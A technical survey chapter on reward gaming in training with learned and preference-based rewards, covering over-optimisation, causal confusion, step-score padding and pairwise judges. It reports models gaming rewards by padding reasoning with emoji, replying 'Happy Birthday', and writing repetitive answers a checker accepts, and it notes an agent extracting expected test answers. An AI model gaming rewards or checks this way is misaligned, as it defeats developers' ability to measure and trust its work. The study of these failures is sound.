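*Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking, means raising the score that training maximises without doing what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to cheat, because training makes any behaviour that scores well more likely. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when they can measure that the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

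### The hopeful argument

The hope that comparisons prevent gaming rests on four premises:

1. Agents game hand-written objectives because those objectives omit things that people care about.
2. Comparisons contain what the objective omitted.
3. A reward model fitted to the comparisons learns it.
4. The reward model stays accurate on the behaviour that training produces.

If all four are true, an agent can raise its learned reward only by behaving better.

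Omissions from the reward explain many cases of gaming. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained only to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. After 400 training steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two scores designed to reflect human preferences had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A fourth score, ICT, correctly predicts people's choices between pictures 88% of the time, yet it rose by 6.2%, so a developer who checked only ICT would have missed the problem.

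Other cases look less like omissions. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer in METR's tests, the fault was that the agent had access to it. If the lack of a rule against reading answers also counts as an omission, the list of possible omissions is endless, and comparisons would have to cover all of it.

A learned reward that captures most of the intended goal can still be gamed if training optimizes it strongly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others. Apart from trivial cases, if no change of policy raises one reward while lowering another, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order. A learned reward that ranks some policies wrongly can therefore be gamed, though a particular agent may never find a way to do it.

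### What comparisons leave out

Labels computed from a metric contain no information that the metric omits, so the argument that learned rewards avoid gaming fails for systems like SWEET-RL and iStar that use these labels. People could judge the comparisons instead, and CASPI's trial with 40 human comparisons suggests that this can help.

Even experts can miss a fault when they compare replies two at a time, if the fault shows only across many replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to reply to patients as a counsellor would, using a reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. During training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a psychologist comparing two replies has little reason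 to mark it down. In a second task, short-story writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Longer episodes might expose such habits. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the agent write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply using the earlier ones as context. The agent's score on an outside test still rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. However, psychologists had not compared whole conversations, and such comparisons might work better.

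### Learning the wrong cause

Even when the comparisons contain everything that matters, the reward model can learn something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew.

They first trained an expert agent on the true reward. To get episodes of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label every pair of episodes, which gave 52,326 comparisons in the largest data set. The inputs to the reward model included all the information needed to work out the true reward. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward and used the true reward to measure its performance. The table shows averages over three runs.

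| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted unseen comparisons very well, but the agents trained on them did badly. In every task, the learned reward gave the bad agent a higher total than the good one (277 compared with 124 in feeding), so poor training of the agents was not the cause.

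In the feeding task, the robot approached the patient's mouth from the front in almost every recorded episode, so the distance to the mouth and the *signed* distance, which turns negative behind it, were nearly the same in the data. The reward model learned the signed version, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had coincided slightly more often with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

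*Causal confusion* is the general term for relying on such accidental associations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in a learned reward. The paper also mentions a related failure in a video game where the coin was always to the right during training, so agents could mistake running right for the goal, which was to get the coin.

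More data helped only in some tasks. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success in the feeding task rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%. In the scratching task, success never exceeded about 1%. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the two larger data sets produced a reward that was roughly right. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

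Better inputs helped more. Removing features that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching agent, and adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved the scratching agent. But a developer who can choose the right features already knows much of what they would need to write the reward by hand.

Agents trained on learned rewards did much worse when inputs were missing. In one version of the feeding task, one such agent succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden.

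These were small networks that worked from lists of measurements, and learned rewards have done well elsewhere, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Atari games. Causal confusion is therefore not inevitable, but developers can't easily detect it from accuracy on held-out comparisons. In one test by Tien and colleagues, reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

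### Over-optimisation

A reward model can also score an agent's present behaviour accurately and its later behaviour inaccurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* models on most of these labels, then selected answers or trained policies for a high proxy score and tracked the gold score.

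They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fitted the gold score:

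best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage, and both depend on the method and the proxy. Each curve rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. At d = 4, the gold score is back where it started, even though the chosen answer now has the highest proxy score out of about 24 million.

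The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons and larger proxies both led to higher gold scores.

Random error alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. The share of any gain in the proxy that is real is then

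Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the error varies as much as the gold score, half of each gain in the proxy score is real. With errors of this kind, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so the proxy's errors must have had some other form, such as larger errors on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation favours.

DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation there too. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted direct alignment methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score.

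### Measurements from 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their theory treats training as a choice among many possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even with perfect information, the agent can do no better than the best of those, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million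 about 4.9.

If p is 0.01, the limit on the gain is about 3.7σ with 50,000 comparisons and about 4.8σ with 5 million. With 50,000 comparisons, a divergence above 6.9 cannot raise the limit further, so extra optimisation only adds a risk of gaming.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

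These experiments selected or reweighted ready-made answers, without reinforcement learning or human labels. The counselling and story-writing experiments of Baldo and colleagues fill part of that gap by using reinforcement learning and reward models trained on human preferences. Over-optimisation still appeared, even with human preferences and newer models: the reward rose throughout, while results on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell.

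### Adding up step scores

When each step earns a reward, an agent can also raise its total by taking more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a small Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. One version received a reward only for correct final answers. Another also received the sum of a process reward model's scores for the steps.

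The added scores made the model worse at mathematics. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. It then continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but any positive score increases the sum. The whole answer earned more than 146 points, of which the five opening steps contributed less than 5.

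The researchers confirmed the cause by editing correct solutions. When they repeated a middle step or added nonsense at the end, the total reward rose.

This process reward model was trained on labelled steps, not on comparisons of whole episodes. Comparisons would discourage padding if the data contained padded episodes that lost, but recorded episodes seldom contain habits that appear only in later training.

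Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. *Clip* replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets 0 and a nonsense step that scores 0.12 gets −0.78, so padding no longer raises the total reward. *Delta* uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drops the score of the last step. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes.

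Both remedies stabilised training for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They limit how much reward a model can get from a wrong score, but they do not correct the score.

### Scoring a chain by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a chain of reasoning by its worst step instead of summing the step scores, on the grounds that one wrong step usually invalidates a proof. Its method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one that minimum score as its return, and gives later steps zero.

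Suppose a model states a sensible plan, makes a calculation error, and then correctly carries the wrong number forward. The scores in the table are invented, and the returns are undiscounted.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Miscalculates | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Carries the number forward | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

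With the sum, training encourages the plan even though the answer is wrong. Stating the plan twice would raise the total from 0.6 to 1.5. With the minimum, repeating the plan leaves the total at −0.5.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r_i by a weight:

w_i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

At their setting of T = 0.1, the miscalculation in the example gets 99.9% of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to almost exactly the minimum score. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

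With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps, and the models learned to write plans without solving the problem. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps when the minimum score was used instead. The table below shows the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five mathematics tests.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
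| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Verified final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, with verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as verified answers and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. But taking the minimum can reward incomplete answers, because leaving out a bad step can raise the score and adding a step never does. In the example, an answer that stopped after the plan would score 0.9.

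In an extreme form of this gaming, models trained only on step scores eventually replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high marks because it scores each step without information on whether anything follows. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the gaming began after 270 training steps, and it appeared in all their experiments without verified answers.

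Adding verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this collapse and gave the best average scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lead over verified answers alone was 5 points, but most of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. The other two models also gained, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Anchoring step scores to verified outcomes works only if the sum of the step scores is controlled. Training with summed scores collapsed even when Cheng and colleagues added the verified answers, and the model that wrote emoji was also rewarded for correct answers. *Gating* links step scores to outcomes more closely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for writing programs in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code. Reasoning that looks good then earns nothing if the program fails, though padding could still raise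 the reward when the program works.

### Staying close to the reference policy

The usual defence against over-optimisation is to penalise divergence from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, agents trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalised agents had a higher proxy score. The penalty therefore prevented some damage but did not help the agent make better use of the reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

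No single limit on divergence from the original policy is safe for every method. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A developer needs an independent measure of quality to find where quality peaks.

Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, which used a second network to estimate how far the agent had strayed from the behaviour the reward model was trained on. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network as well. The weighted imitation in CASPI is a stricter way of keeping an agent close to the behaviour in the training data.

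### Fresh comparisons and several reward models

If an agent learns to spin its arm, a developer can compare the spinning with a normal reach and retrain the reward on that comparison. Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training for this reason, and their agents did poorly when all the labels came at the start.

Tien and colleagues found that adding new comparisons during training did not fix their robots' poor performance, although the reward model remained accurate on test data. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new episodes from the current agent, compared them with one another and with the old episodes, and updated the reward and the agent. They describe the test as preliminary, and different proportions of old and new data might have changed the result.

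Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones. In each new pair, a good reply with none of the habits they had identified beat a reply with at least one. A new agent trained on the retrained reward model also gamed it, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. They retrained it only once, so repeated retraining might still work eventually.

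Another defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by taking the lowest, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Thomas Coste and others and by Jacob Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, though according to the second study's title they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles help when the models make different mistakes, but if every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front, all the models might learn the signed distance.

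Combining rewards that measure different things avoids some of this overlap. Ba and colleagues train image generators on several scores at once and remove a weak reward model when a vision-language model detects signs of gaming. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons. But only 17.1% of pictures improved on all four scores, so the scores still conflicted in most cases.

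### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its mistakes while the agent trains. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the agent's recent replies every five training steps, together with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the replies that scored well and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list:

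reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A reply that scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties earns 0.2. Each penalty stays on the list until no sampled reply triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter agent for 200 steps and measured its quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
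|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties improved benchmark results and lowered reward, as one would expect if part of the extra reward came from gaming. They slowed the decline, but both agents still finished below their best.

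In counselling, the system found 20 habits, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Without penalties, more than 90% of the final replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average was over four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two. About half of the gain on MindEval came from the part that rates whether replies sound natural and free of set phrases. Clinical accuracy rose much less, from 3.54 to 3.73.

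Gaming also spread to text that the reward model never scored. Without penalties, the story-writer's private reasoning went from naming the online forum behind the prompts 1% of the time to 59%. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing.

The evidence is weaker because GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the main counselling results, so its biases may have affected both. A second grader, Kimi K3, also scored the agent without penalties lower at the end (3.54) than at its best (3.85). But both graders are language models, and no patients or psychologists rated the final replies.

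Dynalize also can't penalise a habit until it has appeared. The penalty has no effect once every reply to a prompt shares the habit, because training compares each reply with 15 others to the same prompt. If all 16 begin with "Okay", they all lose 0.5 and the differences between them stay the same.

### The case for verified outcomes

Every learned reward in these experiments had some weakness, so a developer might prefer a score that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach with its reasoning model R1, published in 2025, which it trained by rewarding correct answers. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because of reward hacking.

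A program that compares a final answer with the correct one applies the same test however long training lasts. It stays just as accurate when the agent writes in an unfamiliar way, and elegant steps don't earn a wrong answer a reward. Baldo and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with allowing much longer training than preference models do. The mathematics experiments support this view up to a point. Rewards for correct answers outperformed the summed step scores and avoided the empty replies that ended training on step scores alone.

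But a check can also have faults. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined a reward for verified answers with step scores, which they weighted double. After 360 steps, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then used a program to detect repetition and gave repetitive answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

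A correct answer is also weak evidence of how the model reached it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists right answers from wrong reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking. A pass/fail check gives these answers full marks. The check resists gaming only to the extent that passing it is what people want.

Passing a check is most of what people want for arithmetic and a smaller part of what they want for booking a train, but counselling has no such check. Where a check is missing, developers who want to avoid preference models often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each reply. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, which was the original complaint about hand-written objectives. They also cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly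 with one another when rating a model's replies by a shared rubric.

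## Comparing outputs during training instead of scoring them

Most of the learned rewards described so far are learned from comparisons but score one output at a time. For example, CASPI's network gave the train booking a reward of about 0.23 without needing a second dialogue to compare it with. The network is a *pairwise-trained reward model*, which learns a scoring function from comparisons and then gives the agent scores to train on.

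A *pairwise judge* picks the better of two outputs and doesn't score either one separately. Motif used Llama 2 as a pairwise judge, but only to label data for a reward model. Developers can also use the judge's choices directly as the reward. At each training step, the agent produces several outputs for the same task, the judge compares them, and outputs that win more often get a higher reward.

### Win rates as rewards

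Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use this method to train an image generator. They published it in August 2025 and later revised it. For each text prompt, a generator called FLUX.1-dev produces eight images. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares them in pairs, and each image's reward is its *win rate*:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of images in the group. An image that beats five of the seven others has a win rate of 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages, as it would any other reward.

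Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent a form of gaming they had seen with single-image scores. When they trained the same generator on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the colours became garish, and image quality began to collapse after about 160 training steps.

### Results for image generation

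Wang and colleagues trained every version on the same 5,000 prompts. They tested the versions on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 other prompts with one to five requirements each. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether an image met each requirement. The table also includes GenEval, an older benchmark from another team.

| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
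| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The model trained with the pairwise judge scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench and 3.25 points higher on GenEval than the model trained on UnifiedReward's scores. On UniGenBench, the gains were largest for writing text inside the image (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04), while grammar improved by only 0.84. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of a sample of 400. Wang and colleagues report one figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

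In the control experiment in the table's fourth row, Wang and colleagues scored each group of images with UnifiedReward, compared the scores in pairs, and used the resulting win rates as the reward. The drift towards dark images became much weaker even though the reward model was the same, so replacing scores with win rates seems to have reduced this form of gaming.

However, the control gained only 0.70 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.14 points came with the switch to the pairwise judge, which is a different model from UnifiedReward. The judge may be better at evaluating images, whether or not it sees them in pairs. A cleaner test would use one model both to score single images and to compare them.

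### Small differences and large advantages

Wang and colleagues attribute the gaming to an "illusory advantage". A reward model gives similar images almost the same score, so the standard deviation of the group's scores is tiny. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which turns trivial differences into large advantages. Win rates are spread between 0 and 1, and they argue that this spread makes the advantages more reliable.

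A small example shows a problem with this explanation. Suppose four images have evenly spaced scores, and the best image's score then rises to 0.900. The ranking doesn't change, so the win rates don't either.

| Image | Even scores | Advantage | Scores with an outlier | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.801 | −1.34 | 0.801 | −0.60 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.802 | −0.45 | 0.802 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
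| C | 0.803 | +0.45 | 0.803 | −0.55 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.804 | +1.34 | 0.900 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |

When the scores are evenly spaced, they give the same advantages as win rates. The win rates have a standard deviation more than 300 times as large, but GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however spread out the rewards were. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, but the reward differences it multiplies shrink along with σ.

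Ranking makes a difference when there is an outlier. In this example, using win rates instead of scores lowers image D's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34, but it also widens the trivial gap between A and C from 0.05 to 1.79.

The limit on outliers matters more in larger groups. In a group of G outputs, the highest possible advantage is √(G − 1) with scores and √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)) with a strict ranking. These limits are 2.65 and 1.53 for eight images, and 3.87 and 1.63 for 16.

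This could explain why the control reduced the drift. If UnifiedReward gave an occasional dark image an unusually high score, that image would dominate the update when training on scores but not when training on win rates. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by clipping the advantages in score-based training. They argue that clipping would weaken the updates without removing the incentive to exploit the reward model's biases. But ranking doesn't remove that incentive either, because a darker image still gets a higher reward if UnifiedReward scores it higher.

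Slower training alone is a less likely explanation for why win rates reduced the gaming, because the control's images scored slightly higher on UnifiedReward (3.20) than those of the generator trained on UnifiedReward's scores (3.14). Chance differences between training runs are still a possible explanation.

*EIBench* (2026) tests the effect of small spreads more directly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues train language models to handle emotional conversations, with a second language model playing the user. After each reply, this simulator updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the agent. The outcome reward is 1 if the conversation reaches a target state, 0 if nothing has changed and −1 if it breaks down. Reported scores are these rewards multiplied by 100.

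In their version of GRPO, Zhu and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation or by 0.1, whichever is larger. With this floor, the even scores in the table would get advantages of ±0.015 and ±0.005. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters reached an average score of +22.4 with the floor and +14.4 without it, so amplifying near-ties can harm training. Ranking does not fix this, because the four win rates have a standard deviation of 0.37 and the floor would leave their advantages unchanged.

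An experiment in *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a wide spread of scores is not enough to improve training. Bai and colleagues trained the same image editor with two reward models that score single images. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of the scores within a group had fallen by 50.5% with one reward model and 14.9% with the other, but the two editors performed almost equally well on three tests.

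### Generated driving videos

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses win rates to train a video generator that simulates dangerous traffic. A developer can edit a recorded scene so that a car spins or rolls over, but no real footage of the edited scene exists for the generator to imitate. Without further training, the generator often distorts the cars in these videos.

The generator makes 16 versions of each edited scene. For each car in each frame, a judge compares all 120 pairs of versions. A version's reward is its average win rate, with more weight for cars that take up more of the picture. A win counts only if the judge gives it a probability above 85%, so a close comparison may give neither version a win.

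The judge learned from pairs that needed no human labels. The generator normally receives a rough rendering of the scene for every frame, and its cars look worse if it receives one only for every second or fourth frame. Zhang and colleagues produced videos in all three ways and, in each pair, labelled the car from the video made with more renderings as the winner. The judge therefore learned to recognise the damage caused by missing renderings, which may differ from what people care about in a traffic simulator.

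On pairs held out from training, the judge was right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that scored single images from the same visual features. The scoring model may have been at a disadvantage because its scores lay between 0 and 1. With that range, the Bradley–Terry formula limited the model to predicting a win with at most 73% probability, however obvious the difference was.

To track progress during reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues had the judge compare new videos with ones the generator had made before this training. The judge preferred the new videos more often as training went on. But the same judge supplied the reward, so this would also happen if the generator had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also show frames that they describe as having better car shapes, textures and lighting. Their numerical comparisons with other simulators test the whole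 system, so they do not isolate the effect of the win rates.

### Verdicts that depend on order

A judge may pick a different winner when the order of the two images is reversed. Bai and colleagues tested three general vision-language models on pairs of edited images, showing each pair in both orders. The last column below can be calculated from their figures, because a judge that changes its verdict on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other.

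| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdict changed | Accuracy when the verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-9B was no more consistent than a coin toss, which would change the verdict on half the pairs. The other two models were about equally accurate when their verdicts stayed the same. A developer could therefore have a model judge each pair in both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, but this doubles the number of comparisons. These were general models, and a model trained as a judge might be more consistent.

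Bai and colleagues warn that unreliable verdicts could give an agent contradictory feedback. For win rates within a group, the damage is probably limited, because an image's position in the group is unrelated to its quality. A bias towards the first image therefore adds noise but doesn't push the generator towards any particular kind of picture.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by reversing each verdict with 10% probability. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 from score-based training. Random reversals turn an expected win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w, so better images still win more often on average. The test does not cover biased errors, such as those of a judge that favours dark images, which are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction.

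Zhang and colleagues designed their judge so that order cannot matter. It computes one number for each order, s_12 and s_21, and combines them:

P(image 1 beats image 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_12 − s_21) / 2))

If the network favours whichever image comes first, both numbers rise by the same amount, so the bias cancels. Swapping the images changes P to exactly 1 − P.

### Cyclic preferences

A judge that is consistent on every pair can still have circular preferences. This can happen, for example, if it ranks three images on text, lighting and layout, and prefers whichever image in a pair is better on at least two of these.

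| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A | B | C |
| Lighting | B | C | A |
| Layout | C | A | B |

Suppose image A beats image B on text and layout, B beats image C on text and lighting, and C beats A on lighting and layout. Each image then has a win rate of 1/2, so all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. A model that gives each image a single score can't produce such a cycle, because its scores put the images in order or tie them.

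Cycles also make an output's reward depend on what else the agent produces. If a group contains A, B and ten near-copies of C, then B wins 10 of its 11 comparisons and A wins only one. Training makes B more common, which favours A, and once A is common, C does best. The agent could keep changing its style without improving. The judge in ReinDriveGen can still produce cycles, because its formula only ensures that the verdict on each pair is the same in either order. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their judge's verdicts formed cycles.

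### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring a group of G outputs takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. Wang and colleagues measured both methods on the same hardware for one training step with four groups of images.

| Images per group | Scores | Time | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

With 16 images per group, pairwise judging needed 7.5 times as many evaluations as scoring each image, but took only 4.4 times as long because many comparisons ran in parallel. Bai and colleagues used groups of 24 with several generators. At that size, each prompt would need 276 comparisons instead of 24 scores, or 552 if each pair were judged in both orders. A developer can compare each output with only a few others, but then its reward depends on which outputs it is compared with.

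Bai and colleagues therefore use comparisons to train a reward model that scores single images. The model writes a checklist for the prompt and image, marks each item as met or not, and gives a score from 0 to 10. In the last stage of its training, it scores each image in a pair eight times. It receives a reward for each score of the better image that exceeds the worse image's average by more than a set margin, and for each score of the worse image that falls below the better image's average by more than that margin. A wider gap does not increase the reward. When the researchers instead used a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale.

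With this reward model, FLUX.1-dev improved by 7 points on GenEval, from 66 to 73. Pref-GRPO gained 7.6 points on the same benchmark, from 62.9 to 70.5. The set-ups had different starting scores, so these results can't show which method is better, but they give little reason to think that single scores must do much worse than pairwise comparisons.

Single scores often tie. The model that Bai and colleagues trained gave both images the same score in 12.2% of pairs on one benchmark of generated images and 20.7% on another. If all the images in a group tie, that group gives GRPO no training signal. A pairwise judge has to pick a winner, though its choice between nearly equal images may be arbitrary.

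### Win rates and single turns

A win rate for a finished output is as coarse as a success rate, because GRPO still gives every turn of an episode the same advantage. A judge that ranks complete train-booking dialogues may detect repetitive replies that the success rate doesn't measure, but its ranking doesn't show which turn decided the outcome.

Zhu and colleagues make the same point about pairwise ranking in subjective tasks. In EIBench, the simulator's record of the user's state supplies the missing feedback on each turn. The turn reward r_t is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. The advantage for turn t is

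A_t = A_outcome + 15 · (r_t − r̄)

where r̄ is the average turn reward in that conversation. If three turns have rewards of +0.05, −0.10 and +0.11, the average is 0.02, and the second term adds +0.45, −1.80 and +1.35. As with VETTA's token credit, these adjustments sum to zero and only redistribute credit.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | EIBench score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Outcome reward only | −4.9 |
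| Turn rewards without subtracting the average | +10.0 |
| Turn rewards with the average subtracted | +22.4 |

Qwen3-Max simulated the user in both training and these tests. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulating the user instead, the full method still raised the score from −23.7 to +16.6, so most of the improvement carried over to another simulator.

A developer could use a win rate for A_outcome in this formula, but the turn rewards would still need another source. One option is to have the judge compare alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. With eight replies at each of 13 turns, comparing every pair would take 364 comparisons per conversation, and the judge would have to predict how each reply affects the turns that follow.
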